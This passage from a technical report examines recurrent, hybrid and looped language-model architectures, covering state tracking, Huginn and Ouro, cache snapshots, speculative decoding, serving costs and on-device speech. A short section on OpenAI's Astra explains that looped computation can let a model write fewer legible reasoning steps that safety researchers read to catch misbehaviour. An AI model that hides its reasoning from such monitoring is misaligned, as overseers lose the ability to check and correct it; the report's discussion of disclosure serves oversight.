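William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2024 that Mamba has the same limitation. Its update scales down each part of the state separately and cannot swap two parts. DeltaNet's update can swap them, but only if the writing strength β can exceed 1.

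Suppose a row of the state contains 3 and 8, the key is (1, −1)/√2, and the new value is zero. The update then multiplies the row by *I* − β*kk*ᵀ, where *I* is the matrix that leaves a row unchanged:

- With β = 1, the row becomes 5.5 and 5.5, and the difference is lost.
- With β = 2, it becomes 8 and 3, which is a swap.

Merrill and colleagues allowed β to reach 2 in Olmo Hybrid, following earlier work by Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues. They report that Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear do not allow this. They also tested the larger range in small models. After 128 swaps among five variables, the hybrid was nearly perfect with the larger range and only 36 per cent accurate without it, where guessing would give 20 per cent. The Transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, but it was almost perfect at retrieving one entry from a list of 128 bits. The purely recurrent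 model was only 68 per cent accurate on that retrieval task, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

Another task combined the two skills by requiring the model to follow a series of swaps to determine which entry in a list to retrieve. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can do this for inputs of any length. A purely recurrent model cannot, because it runs out of memory, and neither can a Transformer if the conjecture holds. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a similar advantage without the conjecture, even when the models may write very short notes before answering. With longer notes, a Transformer can record the positions after every swap, so its disadvantage becomes having to write more tokens.

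Other updates can track more complicated changes. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi et al., 2026) modifies Kimi Delta Attention so that its channel factors can be negative and β can reach 2. Each modification can produce a reflection, and two reflections make a rotation. A layer can then count around a cycle, such as the days of the week, by rotating a seventh of a circle for each day. The table lists how many layers are enough for each task.

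| Task | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | Complex KDA |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a switch that is on or off | 1 | 1 |
| Counting around a longer cycle | 2 | 1 |
| Tracking any rearrangement of four objects | 4 | 1 |
| Tracking any rearrangement of five or more objects | 4 | 3 |

Complex KDA runs at 96 to 97 per cent of the speed of the standard version. In models with 1.3 billion weights, it was only about as good at general language modelling, despite its better state tracking. Merrill and colleagues suspect that better state tracking helps explain why Olmo Hybrid learned from less data than Olmo 3. But Kimi Linear, which lacks the larger range of β, also compared well with its all-attention counterpart. If recurrence were restricted, developers would probably lose little state tracking today, since several leading hybrids do not use the updates that make it possible. But they would be unable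 to adopt those updates later.

### Why the practical saving is a hybrid's saving

Developers have a reason to combine attention with recurrent layers even apart from cost, because attention is better at retrieving exact details and suitable recurrent layers are better at following long series of changes. A purely recurrent model would save more memory than a hybrid, but its weaker recall makes it a poor replacement for a general-purpose chatbot or coding agent.

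Developers could also keep very few attention layers. Going from 3 recurrent layers per attention layer to 24 would shrink the cache by another factor of about six, but in Wang and colleagues' tests it lowered the average RULER score from 0.397 to 0.338. That loss might be acceptable in a model that only handles short conversations, but such a model's cache is already small. Long tasks would benefit most from a smaller cache, but they are also the most likely to need an exact detail from early in the text. Realistically, developers can therefore expect a cache four to eight times smaller, as in hybrids such as K3 and Ling 2.5.

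## Models that run the same layers repeatedly

A rule with the narrow scope would apply to looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly for each token, but not to K3 or Ling 2.5. Looping lets a model do more processing with a given number of weights but does not shrink the KV cache, so developers would lose that extra processing rather than the savings on long texts.

### Inside the loop

*One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) divides a looped model into an input block and an output block, which each run once, and a recurrent block between them, which can run any number of times. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn this way, with two layers in the input block, four in the recurrent block and two in the output block. To produce a token, Huginn goes through these steps:

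1. The input block turns the text so far into lists of numbers, *e*.
2. The model fills a working state, *s*₀, with random numbers.
3. The recurrent block combines *e* with the state to compute a new state, *s*₁ = *R*(*e*, *s*₀).
4. The same block runs again on the new state, so that *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), until the model stops.
5. The output block turns the last state into probabilities for the next token.

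Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, averaging 32. With 32 loops, its eight stored layers perform as much computation as 132 layers run once each.

An old method for finding square roots has the same structure. To find the square root of 10, it starts with any guess *s* and repeatedly replaces it with the average of *s* and 10/*s*. Starting from 1, this gives 5.5, 3.66, 3.20 and then 3.162, which is correct to three decimal places. Starting from 5 leads to the same answer. The number 10 has to enter at every step, because otherwise the result could depend only on the first guess. Geiping and colleagues feed *e* into every loop for the same reason. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that in many of the models studied, each layer in the loop also approaches a fixed output of its own as the loop repeats.

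### Deciding when to stop

The simplest policy is to run the same number of loops for every token. Huginn can also stop early, once its prediction barely changes from one loop to the next. Early stopping hardly changed its score on a test of conversation (5.56, compared with 5.63 without it). Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than school mathematics questions.

Ouro, a pair of looped models from ByteDance and several universities, learns when to stop looping. A gate gives the probability of stopping after each loop if the model has not already stopped (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*). Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops. The total probability of having stopped is then 0.1 after one loop, 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 after two, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.82 after three. The model stops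 once this total reaches a threshold set by the operator, so it runs three loops with a threshold of 0.8 and two with a threshold of 0.5.

Such a gate tends to choose the maximum number of loops every time unless training discourages it. Later loops get more training, so they improve and are used even more. Zhu and colleagues therefore rewarded the gate for spreading its choices, then trained it separately to continue only when another loop would improve the prediction. The smaller Ouro model scored 66 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with an average of 2.5 loops, and 67 per cent with all four.

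### What Huginn and Ouro achieved

Huginn has 3.5 billion weights, 1.5 billion of them in the layers it repeats, and its developers trained it on 800 billion tokens. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, it solved none of the problems when it ran those layers once and 35 to 42 per cent when it ran them 32 times, depending on how strictly the researchers graded the format of the answers.

Geiping and colleagues also trained the same architecture with a single pass through the recurrent block. After 180 billion tokens, this version solved about 2 per cent of the GSM8K problems, while Huginn at the same stage solved 9 to 10 per cent. They say looping helped most on hard tasks and made less difference to recalling scientific facts, but their results only partly support this. Huginn's lead was 7.4 points on SciQ, their example of simple recall, but only 2.2 on the harder ARC challenge questions.

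When Huginn runs its repeated layers 32 times, it needs about as many operations per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights. Yet on most general tests it roughly matched OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights. OLMo was trained on three times as much text, but Huginn still used about one and a half times as much training computation. Huginn was also hard to train. In one failed run it came to treat every token alike, and in another it learned to ignore the loop.

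Ouro's results are much stronger. The smaller model has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Zhu and colleagues trained both on 7.7 trillion tokens. They started with eight loops but cut to four when training became unstable. The last column below is for a version trained further in written reasoning.

| Loops | Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | Ouro 2.6B, MMLU | Ouro 2.6B-Thinking, AIME 2024 |
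|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 64.7 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 39.0 |

The jump from one loop to two exaggerates the value of looping, because training made Ouro dependent on several loops. Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary model of about the same size, scores 61 on MMLU in a single pass. Ouro also gets worse when it runs more loops than it was trained with, so an operator can't keep improving its answers by adding loops.

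Looping seems to help a model use facts rather than store them. In small experiments with invented biographies, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of information per weight. But on nested arithmetic, three layers looped four times got 92 per cent of the longest expressions right, while an ordinary 12-layer model that did the same number of operations got 35 per cent. Six layers looped twice also got 35 per cent, so the advantage depended on how many layers were looped and how many times.

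### Small puzzle solvers

Much smaller looped networks have done well on puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes the two best-known designs. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) couples two recurrent modules that update at different rates. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single network that repeatedly refines a working state and its current answer. HRM has 27 million weights and TRM only 7 million, yet their developers reported scores of about 40 and 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles that many large language models did poorly on.

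The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, measured HRM's score on hidden puzzles at 32 per cent, then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of similar size made little difference. Much of the score came from an outer loop in which the model refines its previous attempt, especially during training. Training on altered copies of the puzzles was also essential. The result supports some form of looping, but not the brain-inspired hierarchy that gave HRM its name. It also does not carry over easily to a chatbot, because each of these networks learns a narrow type of puzzle. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes tiny recursive models as useful for hard reasoning tasks with little training data.

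### Larger models with fewer loops

Loopie, from July 2026, has 20 billion weights, uses 2 billion of them for each token, and loops only twice. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) concede that a developer with *N* times the computation usually does better with *N* times the weights than with *N* loops. They therefore compared Loopie with an ordinary 30-billion-weight model that took the same time to train, and report that Loopie did substantially better.

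The researchers first cut the ordinary model's 48 layers to 24 and ran each one twice in a row. This left the number of operations unchanged but halved the intermediate results that the chips had to store during training. The spare memory allowed bigger batches, which ran more efficiently, and the researchers used the time saved to train a wider model with 27 layers. This model, Loopie, does about 42 per cent more computation per token than the ordinary model in the same training time.

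That gain comes from using less memory. An ordinary model could probably get some of it too, by keeping intermediate results only at every second layer and recomputing the rest. Gao and colleagues did not vary this setting. The extra 42 per cent also remains when the finished model runs, although its weights take up a third less space.

*Intern-S2-Mobius* (August 2026) describes another design, which loops a few layers and lets them read from a large shared memory on every pass. More loops don't always improve a model, though. In a test with models of about 100 million weights, *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reports that a model with three loops and no stabilising technique had a perplexity of 27.61, worse than the 26.26 of a single-pass model, even though the looped model ran three times as many layers.

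### Less weight memory, more computing time

The table compares Ouro 1.4B with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has similar average quality. It assumes two bytes per number and an H100 chip, which reads about 3.35 TB of memory a second. It counts all of Ouro's weights as looped, which slightly overstates the work Ouro does.

| | Ouro 1.4B, four loops | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67 | 73 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 71 | 71 |
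| GSM8K | 79 | 73 |
| Memory for weights | 2.8 GB | 8 GB |
| Operations per token | 11.2 billion | 8 billion |
| Layers run in sequence | 96 | 36 |
| Time to read weights, one user | 3.3 ms | 2.4 ms |
| KV cache per token, one cache per loop | 786 KB | 147 KB |
| KV cache per token, loops sharing one cache | 197 KB | 147 KB |

Ouro needs about a third of the memory for weights but does 40 per cent more arithmetic. It doesn't read less data either, because a chip can't hold 2.8 GB of weights next to its arithmetic units and has to fetch them again for every loop. A single user would wait at least 1.4 times as long per token, and perhaps up to 2.7 times as long if a fixed delay at each layer takes most of the time.

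The cache can also cancel the memory saving. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that standard software stores separate keys and values for each loop. With that setup, Ouro's larger cache uses up the 5.2 GB it saves on weights once the machine holds about 8,000 tokens across all users. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro could keep only the last loop's cache while writing its answer, with almost no loss on GSM8K and a drop of two points on a harder mathematics test. This raises the break-even point to about 106,000 tokens. Some of the remaining gap in cache size is unrelated to looping, because Qwen3's query heads share keys and values and Ouro's do not.

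Looping makes most sense for one person using a small device with little memory. A provider with many users can share each stored copy of the weights among them, so it gains less from saving memory, but it still has to run the extra loops for every token.

### More layers or written steps

With separate weights for each loop, Ouro 1.4B would become an ordinary 96-layer model with about 5.6 billion weights. It would run at about the same speed, but its weights would take up 11.2 GB instead of 2.8 GB. In principle it could do everything the looped model does, since training could give each copy of the layers the same weights. Ouro's experiment on a toy arithmetic task suggests that training doesn't always find such a solution. Blayney and colleagues found that each loop tends to go through the same stages of processing as an ordinary model, which is some evidence that extra layers are a close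 substitute.

The other substitute is written reasoning, which most leading models already use. Ouro makes four passes through its 24 layers for each token, so a 100-token answer takes 400 passes. An ordinary 24-layer model could use the same 400 passes to write 300 tokens of reasoning and then the answer. Looping doesn't lengthen the text, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes in comparing the two methods. Geiping and colleagues add that looping doesn't require special training examples with worked solutions. But written reasoning lets a model spend hundreds of extra passes on a hard problem, far more than Ouro's four loops allow.

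Developers can also combine looping with written reasoning. After training on written solutions, Ouro 1.4B scored 65 per cent on AIME 2024 and 46 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 61 and 51 per cent for Qwen3-4B. These scores suggest that looping helped a small model reason in writing, but not that it made writing unnecessary.

### OpenAI's Astra

The narrow scope would matter much more commercially if a leading model turned out to be looped. In September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra used recurrent depth. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it. Pachocki wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Outsiders cannot calculate a loop count from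 this because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, and an ordinary model with more layers would fit his statement equally well.

Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, writes that looping can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt. Each loop adds operations, but looping could still lower the total if it let OpenAI use a smaller model or have the model write fewer reasoning steps. Many safety researchers worry about models writing fewer steps, because they read those steps to check whether a model is misbehaving. OpenAI says it limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible.

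Pachocki promised more detail about the architecture. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which announced a successor in November, has sections on coding, cybersecurity, safety and price, but none on architecture. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to publish regular, externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. A regulator could find the loops in an open-weight model by reading its code, but without such disclosure it would have to rely on a closed developer's own account of how its model works.

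## Measurements from data centres, devices and live speech

Apart from looping, the commercial case for recurrence depends on long texts, where calculations and controlled trials put a hybrid's saving at roughly a factor of four. In both, the machine reads each request from start to finish as a new text. In a data centre, the machine has already processed much of the incoming text, and reusing that work is harder with a recurrent state than with a KV cache.

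### Reusing a shared opening

Each time a user adds a message, the model receives the whole conversation again. Providers use prefix caching to avoid repeating the prefill. The machine keeps the caches of earlier requests, finds the longest opening that a new request shares with an earlier one, and processes only what follows.

Coding agents depend heavily on this. SemiAnalysis tests models on recorded sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code. The median turn in these sessions has 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens, and the median session has 65 turns. In theory, about 95 per cent of the input could come from the cache. A typical turn would then need about 7,000 tokens of prefill instead of 142,000, and this twentyfold reduction is much larger than the one recurrence provides.

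Full attention suits prefix caching because a stored key or value never changes. Suppose one user sends the earlier passage about the shed and gate codes, and another sends its first three sentences followed by a question. An attention layer can reuse the entries for those three sentences and ignore the entries for the fourth. A recurrent layer has already written 9305 over 4172 and can't reverse its updates to recover the old state. Unless the machine saved a copy of the state after the third sentence, it has to process the first three sentences again.

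Saving a copy of the recurrent state after every token would solve the problem but take an impractical amount of memory. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, gives the sizes for K3 on eight chips in *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). On each chip, one copy takes about 54 MB, as much as the attention cache for 2,000 tokens at about 27 KB per token. Saving a copy after every token of a million-token text would take about 54 TB per chip.

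### Snapshots for Kimi K3

Providers instead save snapshots, or checkpoints, of the state at a few chosen points. vLLM at first stored recurrent states in large blocks, each covering several thousand tokens, and requests could reuse a state only if they shared a whole block. With blocks of 4,000 tokens, two requests that shared their first 3,900 could reuse nothing. In a preview of its K3 support, vLLM (2026) describes a redesign that lets a match end inside a block. The software copies the saved state before the new request changes it, so other requests can still use the original.

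vLLM then has to decide which states to save, and vLLM's guide to the released model sets out three rules:

- It saves the state at the end of each prompt, because the next turn of a conversation usually starts by repeating everything up to that point.
- It can also save the state at regular intervals, for example every 32,000 tokens. A provider that mostly serves ordinary conversations can turn this off.
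- It saves the state at the end of a shared opening the second time that opening appears, since one appearance doesn't show that anyone will use it again.

Suppose three users ask different questions about the same 50,000-token code repository. After the first request, the machine has a snapshot at 32,000 tokens and another at the end of the prompt, which the other users can't reuse because their questions differ. The second request matches the attention cache for all 50,000 tokens but has to resume from the 32,000-token snapshot, so the machine processes 18,000 tokens again. This time it saves a snapshot at the end of the repository, and the third request resumes there.

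SGLang takes a similar approach. It saves a new snapshot where two texts diverge, and it can delete a snapshot while keeping the attention cache around it. These methods were still changing when K3 came out. vLLM normally turns prefix caching on by default, but for K3 providers had to turn it on themselves.

### Memory over a long session

The snapshots make the memory for recurrent layers grow with the length and number of texts a provider wants to reuse. SemiAnalysis makes the same point about K3, whose state has a fixed size only at a single position in a text.

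The table uses LMSYS's sizes to estimate the effect for a coding session that reaches 200,000 tokens over 65 turns. The first column of figures is for eight chips that each hold a full copy of the attention cache. The second is for eight chips that split one copy, an option called decode context parallelism in SGLang.

| Memory per chip | Full cache on each chip | Cache divided among chips |
|---|---|---|
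| Hypothetical K3 with MLA in all 93 layers | 20.9 GB | 2.6 GB |
| K3, current state only | 5.5 GB | 0.7 GB |
| K3, with a snapshot every 32,000 tokens | 5.8 GB | 1.1 GB |
| K3, with those and a snapshot at all 65 prompt ends | 9.3 GB | 4.6 GB |

With regular snapshots alone, most of the saving remains in the first column, but in the second it drops from 3.6 times to about 2.5. Keeping a snapshot of every prompt end on divided chips would use more memory than the all-MLA model. That is a worst case, since the next turn normally needs only the latest one, and providers can delete the others or move them to slower memory. The saving in service therefore depends on how well the software predicts which snapshots it will need.

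When the guess is wrong or memory runs out, the losses are large. SemiAnalysis ran its coding sessions on a machine with eight B300 chips, which had room for about 3.25 million tokens of cache after loading K3's weights. Throughput rose until about eight sessions were running at once. Beyond that, sessions began pushing one another's caches out of memory, and cache reuse fell from a possible 95 per cent to below 10 per cent. With reuse that low, a typical turn needs at least 128,000 tokens of prefill, about 18 times as many as at 95 per cent.

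An all-MLA version of K3 would fit only about 840,000 tokens in the same space. If the trouble began at the same fraction of capacity, it would start at two sessions instead of eight. Handling more sessions in the same space is probably the greatest benefit of recurrence to a provider, greater than the speed of any single answer.

However, dividing the attention cache among chips raises capacity by more than recurrence does. In LMSYS's replay of real coding sessions, K3 had room for 1.5 million tokens when each chip held a full copy of the cache, and throughput collapsed at 16 sessions. With a divided cache, it had room for 12.2 million tokens, and throughput was still rising at 48 sessions. An all-attention model could use the same method. K3's recurrent states cannot be divided this way because they have no token positions, and LMSYS reports that once the cache is divided, these states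 limit how many requests can run.

The same setting affected a launch-day test of K3 in two serving programs, described in *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026). When the input grew from 64,000 to 200,000 tokens, decoding throughput fell by a factor of 3.29 in vLLM but only 1.25 in SGLang. The article attributes the difference mainly to SGLang's divided cache. The two programs also differed in other settings, so the test is not a basis for ranking them, but it shows how much the measured slowdown from a long text can vary for one model on one machine.

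### Undoing rejected drafts

Providers speed up text generation with speculative decoding. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Attention layers can discard the cached entries for rejected tokens, but a recurrent layer has already mixed those tokens into its state, so the system needs a way to restore the earlier state.

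The first solution was to keep a separate copy of the state for each drafted token. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang* (2025) reports that this worked well for one user of Qwen3-Next; the model produced 257 tokens a second with a two-token draft window and 307 with a three-token one. But K3 has 6,624 recurrent heads, each with a 64 KB state, so the copies needed to check eight tokens would take about 3.5 GB per request across the machine, eight times as much as the state itself.

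LMSYS reduced this about 32-fold with a method called ReplaySSM. By the same arithmetic, 3.5 GB becomes about 110 MB. ReplaySSM saves the inputs to each update (the key, the value and the settings for fading and writing) instead of copying the state after each drafted token. After the large model accepts or rejects the drafted tokens, ReplaySSM repeats only the updates for the accepted ones. The resulting state has to match the original exactly. An early version recalculated the fading with a slightly different formula, and the state gradually drifted while the answers still looked correct.

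ReplaySSM frees memory, so the machine can accept several times as many requests before queuing them. It doesn't make any single step faster. An all-MLA model wouldn't need the method, so part of the engineering behind hybrids goes into recovering advantages that attention already has.

Serving software for hybrids has improved quickly in more basic ways too. Older versions of vLLM required the provider to guess how many users to reserve recurrent memory for. The program could crash if the guess was too high, and left capacity unused if it was too low. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025) compares one of these versions with a rewritten one on prompts of 32,000 tokens. Throughput rose by 2 to 18 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2, which has 12 billion weights, and by up to 91 per cent for a small IBM model, with no change to either model. Speeds measured on early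 software may therefore understate how fast hybrids can run.

### KV throughput

Because prefill and decode put such different loads on a chip, large providers often run them on separate machines. The first machine then has to send the cache to the second. *Prefill-as-a-Service*, from Moonshot and Tsinghua University, measures the load this puts on the network. The measure in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) is KV throughput:

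KV throughput = size of the cache ÷ time taken by prefill

For example, a trillion-weight hybrid model at Moonshot takes 1.84 seconds to process 32,000 tokens and produces 701 MiB of cache and state, which comes to 3.2 gigabits per second. A lower rate means the machines can use a slower connection. The table shows the results for six published models, each on eight H200 chips.

| Model | Layers that limit the cache | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
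|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | Recurrent, 3 in 4 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Recurrent, 3 in 4 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Ring-2.5-1T | Recurrent, 7 in 8 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Sliding window, 5 in 6 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | None | 4.9 | 32.9 | 59.9 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | None | 4.1 | 22.4 | 33.4 | 21.5 |

At 32,000 tokens, the recurrent Qwen model puts a quarter as much load on the network as the older all-attention Qwen, but at 1,000 tokens their loads are equal. The paper's most striking comparison, a 13-fold reduction, is between MiniMax-M2.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash, but MiMo has no recurrent layers. Ring-2.5-1T puts the lowest load on the network for long texts, partly because of MLA. The paper attributes a 4.5-fold reduction in the model's cache to MLA and a further eightfold reduction to the recurrent layers.

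SemiAnalysis recommends KV throughput as a general guide to how efficiently a model uses its cache, but this seems too generous because a model can score well simply by being slow. Doubling the prefill time halves the figure. The all-attention models score better at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000 because their prefill time grows faster than their cache. The measure is useful for planning a network, but it doesn't show which model costs less to run.

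The memory sizes behind the measure are better evidence. Moonshot's internal hybrid has the same three-to-one layout as Kimi Linear. Its cache and state take up 191 MiB at 1,000 tokens and 2,316 MiB at 128,000, which implies a fixed part of about 174 MiB plus 17 MiB per thousand tokens. With MLA in every layer, the growing part would be four times as large and there would be no fixed part. Recurrence therefore starts to save memory at around 3,400 tokens, and at 128,000 it reduces memory use by a factor of about 3.7, close to the limit of four. The calculated memory saving thus appears in a real system, at least before the provider adds snapshots.

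A smaller cache also gives providers more choice about where to put their machines. The paper models a service in which 32 H200 chips at one site handle long prompts and 64 cheaper H20 chips at another do the rest. This arrangement has 54 per cent more throughput than 96 H20 chips at a single site, or about 15 per cent more for the same money. The connection between the sites carries an average of 13 gigabits per second and has a capacity of 100. MiniMax-M2.5 would need well over 200 in the same arrangement, but MiMo would need only about 19. Developers could therefore keep this benefit under a rule against recurrence by using sliding windows, if the model still recalled enough.

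### Speeds reported for Kimi K3 and Ling 2.5

In July 2026, vLLM reported that K3 produced 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 GB300 chips, and 370 with speculative decoding. On eight chips, it produced 111 and 331. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. The large model accepted about 4.7 tokens per step on coding and 2.6 on creative writing. vLLM's instructions for repeating the eight-chip test use random text for the run without speculative decoding and predictable tasks for the run with it, so the threefold gain is a favourable case.

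We can learn almost nothing about recurrence from these figures, because nobody has published a K3 with MLA in every layer for comparison and the prompts were only about 8,000 tokens long. At that length, using MLA in every layer would increase the data each of eight chips reads per token by at most about 8 per cent, even if every chip had to read a full copy of the cache. Reading data also takes up only a small part of each step, which lasts 9 milliseconds at 111 tokens a second. GB300 chips could read everything they need in one or two milliseconds. LMSYS found that most of the time for one user went on starting hundreds of small operations and passing results between chips.

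Better software had a much larger effect. LMSYS raised K3's speed for one user from 44 to 113 tokens a second without speculative decoding, and to about 423 with it. *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (Yang Liang, 2026) reports that Nvidia engineers reached 842 tokens a second in October on 16 GB300 chips with speculative decoding, 1.73 times the speed of standard vLLM. Comparing K3 in October with an all-attention model in July would mostly measure three months of software improvements.

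K3's recurrent layers may slow it down a little on short texts. LMSYS puts the weights of the 69 recurrent layers at about 61 GB (roughly 0.9 GB per layer) and those of the 24 MLA layers at about 11 GB (roughly 0.5 GB per layer). Replacing each recurrent layer with an MLA layer would therefore remove about 29 GB of weights that the chips have to read at every step. But a developer would probably use those weights elsewhere in the model, which is another reason only a matched pair of models can settle the question.

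Ling 2.5 reportedly has 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2, an older Moonshot model of about the same total size. This comparison is more informative than K3's speeds because K2 uses MLA in every layer, while Ling uses it in only one layer out of eight. The result is plausible, since Ling's layout can shrink the cache by at most a factor of eight and the reported gain is below that. But the two models come from different companies and differ in their experts, their dimensions and the software written for them. These differences could account for some of the gain, or they could have reduced it, in which case recurrence contributed more than the 3.5 suggests.

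### What prices reveal

A model's price depends even less directly on its architecture. At the end of July, the lowest price for K3 among the providers SemiAnalysis checked was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. K3.1 Pro, released in October, costs $2 and $10, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The two models have the same number of weights and the same recurrent layers, but K3.1 Pro also has sparse attention, and vLLM stores its cache in a more compact format. The one-third price cut could therefore reflect lower costs, stronger competition or both.

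Moonshot also sells a faster version. Its product site, Kimi, advertises two to three times the speed, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists it at exactly double the price. Moonshot can get more speed by putting fewer users on each machine, which raises the cost per token. A twofold price difference between two models may therefore have nothing to do with their layers.

Price comparisons between companies can wrongly suggest that recurrence is more expensive. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, calculated that a million tokens of input and a million of output cost $12 with K3.1 Pro and $0.75 with either DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at off-peak times or MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Both cheaper models rely on sparse attention, as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and vLLM (2026) describe. K3.1 Pro, which uses recurrence, costs 16 times as much, but it is Moonshot's most capable model and the other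 two are budget models. Huxiu reports that Moonshot is developing a budget model of its own.

Moonshot's price for cached input reflects how the model works. Input tokens that it can reuse from a cache are charged at $0.20 per million, a tenth of the normal price. The median coding turn would cost about 29 cents with no reuse and 4.6 cents with 95 per cent reuse. For this kind of customer, the quality of the snapshots affects the bill more than shrinking the cache to a quarter of its size would by itself.

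### Phones and laptops

A phone or laptop usually serves one user at a time, which is when a large model gains least from recurrence. Small models can gain more because their caches are large compared with their weights. For one user, Qwen3-4B compressed to half a byte per weight reads as much cache as weights once the context reaches about 13,600 tokens, compared with 427,000 for Llama-3-70B.

The figures in the next table are calculated, not measured. They compare Qwen3-4B with a hypothetical hybrid in which 27 of the 36 layers each have a 2.1 MB recurrent state, on a phone that reads 60 GB from memory per second. The calculation leaves out delays from arithmetic and software.

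| Tokens | Cache, all attention | Cache and state, hybrid | Tokens per second, all attention | Tokens per second, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 GB | 0.09 GB | 28 | 28 |
| 8,000 | 1.2 GB | 0.35 GB | 19 | 25 |
| 32,000 | 4.7 GB | 1.2 GB | 9 | 18 |
| 128,000 | 18.9 GB | 4.8 GB | 3 | 9 |

At 1,000 tokens, enough for most questions to a phone assistant, the user would notice no difference. At 32,000, the hybrid is twice as fast and saves 3.5 GB, which may determine whether the model can run alongside the phone's other programs. At 128,000, the all-attention model's cache would not fit on most phones. The hybrid should also use less energy per token on long texts because it moves less data, although the energy needed for the weights stays the same.

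Real devices could fall short of these figures. In vLLM's tests of the small IBM hybrid, one version of the rewritten software was slower than the old one when there were few users, because of the time the main processor took to start each operation. Those tests ran on an H100, but a phone serving one person also has little other work to hide the delay. Newer recurrent layers have also had much less tuning on most devices than attention, which has been tuned for years.

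### Live speech

Unlike text, live speech has to be processed as fast as it arrives. If a speech model divides sound into 12.5 frames a second and treats each frame as a token, it has to process each frame within 80 milliseconds to keep up with the speaker. An hour of sound contains 45,000 of these frames.

If the model were the size of Qwen3-4B and ran on the same phone, full attention would keep up for about 25 minutes, when reading the cache and weights would take the full 80 milliseconds of each frame. The hybrid would keep up for about 97 minutes. A model with only recurrent layers would take about 36 milliseconds per frame however long the person spoke, which is the strongest case for recurrence on any device. Such a model would suit a hearing aid, a live translator or a meeting recorder that never restarts.

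Sliding-window attention could meet the same deadline. With a one-minute window, the phone would take about 35 milliseconds per frame, however long the recording. The model would lose direct access to anything said more than a minute earlier, whereas a recurrent state might still hold the topic or the speaker's accent. A minute of context may be plenty for transcription. A voice assistant that has to retrieve a name from the start of a meeting would need more, but a recurrent state doesn't store exact names reliably either.

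Most spoken requests are far too short for the fully recurrent model to save memory, which it starts to do only after about 41 seconds of speech. A ten-second command has 125 frames, and its attention cache would take about 18 MB, compared with 75 MB for the recurrent model's state. If a recurrent speech system answers a short command faster than an attention-based one, the reason is more likely to be a smaller model, better software or starting to speak before the whole answer is ready.

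## Saving cost without recurrence

If a rule prohibited recurrent states, few developers would go back to full attention in every layer. They have several other ways to reduce the compute and memory that long texts require, so they would lose only recurrence's advantage over the best of these. The alternatives differ in what they reduce. Doing less arithmetic mostly speeds up prefill, storing less in memory makes room for more users, and reading less from memory per token speeds up decoding.

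### What each method saves

Llama-3-70B uses grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share the same keys and values. It has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so its cache is 8 times smaller than if each query head had its own keys and values. The chip also reads 8 times less data from the cache, because it fetches each key once and compares it with 8 queries. GQA saves no arithmetic, because the chip still makes every comparison.

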